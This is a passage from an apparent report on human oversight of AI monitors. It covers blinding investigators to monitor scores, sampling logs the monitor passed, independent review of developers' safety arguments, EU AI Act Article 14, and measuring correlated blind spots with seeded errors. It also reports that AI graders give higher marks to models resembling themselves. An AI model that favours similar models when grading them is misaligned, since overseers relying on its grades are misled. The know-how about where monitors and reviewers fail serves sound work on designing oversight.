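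A raw log can also reveal an earlier judgment. When Chaughule and colleagues hid the score from the judge, the evidence still revealed it, because the AI agent that gathered the evidence had seen the score. Details such as the number of wallets the agent looked up distinguished high-scoring cases from low-scoring ones fairly well. The small Llama model flagged every case when the score was hidden, so blinding is of little use when the judge can't understand the evidence.

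The investigator should probably start with a standard set of logs, collected the same way for every case, and record her view before she opens the monitor's reasons and score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats warning technology and an organisation's rules as separate parts of oversight. An organisation can therefore change the order in which investigators see things without replacing the monitor. When waiting could cause harm, she should see everything at once, and a colleague can review the case blind later.

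She also needs cases that the monitor passed. Suppose it reads 100,000 logs and raises 1,000 alerts, of which investigators confirm 400. Those numbers don't show how many problems it missed. If investigators then check a random 500 of the other 99,000 logs and find two real problems, the estimate is about 400 missed problems, or half of the total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 50 to 1,400. Even if they found none, there could still be up to about 600. At 20 minutes each, the 500 checks take 167 hours, so it makes sense to sample more heavily where the possible harm is greatest.

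If these logs go into the ordinary queue unmarked, they also help to keep the investigator blind to the monitor's verdict.

### Reviewing a finished safety argument

An outside reviewer of a developer's safety argument can't be blind to its conclusion, because a developer is very unlikely to submit an argument that its model is too dangerous to release. Recchia and colleagues point out that just guessing what a trusted system would say can influence an evaluator. Guessing what a respected developer would say probably has the same effect.

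The reviewer could start from a description of the model and its intended use, and write down which tests she would want and what results would worry her before seeing the results or the argument. This is like an auditor predicting a figure before opening the client's books. The reviewer would then notice if the developer had left out a test on her list, whereas someone who began with a well-organised argument might never have thought of that test.

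This takes more of the reviewer's time, and it works only if the developer hands over all its test results, including those it didn't use in the argument. It is also harder than in auditing, because a new model may have abilities that nobody knows how to test. In that case the reviewer's list could be no better than the developer's.

Ghanem notes that a long-standing engineering standard for independent verification considers whether the reviewer is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. A reviewer could pass all three tests and still depend on the same AI model as the developer, so organisational independence is not enough. Suppose the developer reports that three leading models from different companies graded its model's answers and found nothing dangerous. If these models resemble the three that Hossain and colleagues tested, they provide only about as much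 evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and a reviewer who reruns the test with a fourth leading model adds very little. It would be better to have people grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the AI grades.

AI reviewers may also favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others and found that the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). A reviewer who uses an AI assistant should therefore check how similar it is to the model under review.

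### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It does not govern how a developer checks a general-purpose model before release. Overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

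Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. Nearly a third of the dermatopathologists in the biopsy trial believed first diagnoses didn't influence them, and experience in auditing suggests warnings are a weak remedy. The article doesn't require anyone to hide the system's output or to record a human judgment first, though it doesn't prevent a company from doing either.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

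"Separately" suggests that the two people should each do their own check, but the Article doesn't say whether the second may know the first's answer. The Act's preamble says that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. Both people also know that the system has found a match, because they are verifying it. A blurred photograph that misled the system could mislead both of them too. To make the two checks more independent, a company could hide each person's answer from the other and mix in pairs of faces that the system had not matched.

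Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification.

### Measuring whether the checks are independent

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes substantive review, in which someone actively questions the evidence, from ceremonial review, in which someone does little more than sign. It warns that overloaded reviewers drift towards ceremonial review, particularly when the AI's output reads well. Both kinds of review produce the same signed form, so an organisation needs other measurements to tell them apart.

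| Safeguard | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgment before the verdict appears | How often the overseer agrees unprompted | A full unaided judgment on each case | People may answer carelessly or guess the verdict |
| Seeded errors mixed with sound cases | Errors caught and false alarms raised | Expert time to write realistic cases | Covers only the kinds of error someone thought of |
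| Override rate | How often the overseer changes the outcome | Almost none | A low rate may mean a good AI or an inattentive overseer |
| Blind checks of cases the AI passed | Problems that never reached a person | Many hours for few finds | Very uncertain when problems are rare |
| Comparing misses on real and seeded flaws | Whether two layers share blind spots | A supply of known flaws of both kinds | Real flaws that nobody ever found don't count |

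The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and to misread. An overseer who overrules the AI on 2% of cases may be correcting all its errors, if it is wrong on 2%, or she may be overruling it at random. Seeded errors help to distinguish these possibilities. If she catches 40 of 50, she is clearly reading the cases, and her true catch rate is probably between about 69% and 91%.

To test whether the AI's verdict affects the overseer, the organisation could attach a "safe" verdict to some seeded errors and no verdict to others. If the true catch rates were 80% without a verdict and 60% with a "safe" verdict, about 80 errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisation would also need to include sound cases, because overseers who reject cases indiscriminately can easily have a high catch rate, as Chen and colleagues' overseers show. It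 must remove the seeded cases before anyone acts on them.

Ghanem proposes the comparison in the table's last row. It divides the share of the developer's own flaws that a reviewer misses by the share she misses among flaws that someone else planted. If she misses 30% of the developer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, which suggests that she and the developer have the same blind spots. The ratio could also be high because the planted flaws were easier to find, so they should come from real failures in other systems where possible. Ghanem offers the ratio as a way to test a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured it across AI systems that build, defend and attack the same software.

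Evaluators can also use seeded errors to measure how independent two layers are and how much of that independence is lost when human overseers see the AI monitor's verdicts. They would first give the same 200 errors to the monitor and to overseers who can't see its verdicts. These overseers would review all 200, including those the monitor passes, which would normally never reach a person. If each layer misses 40, independent misses would coincide on eight errors. If they coincide on 16, the correlation is 0.25. The evaluators would then give the 200 errors to similar overseers who can see the monitor's verdicts. If these overseers also miss 40, but the monitor missed 24 of the same errors, the correlation has risen to 0.5, even though the human miss rate is unchanged. At 15 minutes per case, the 400 human reviews would take 100 hours.
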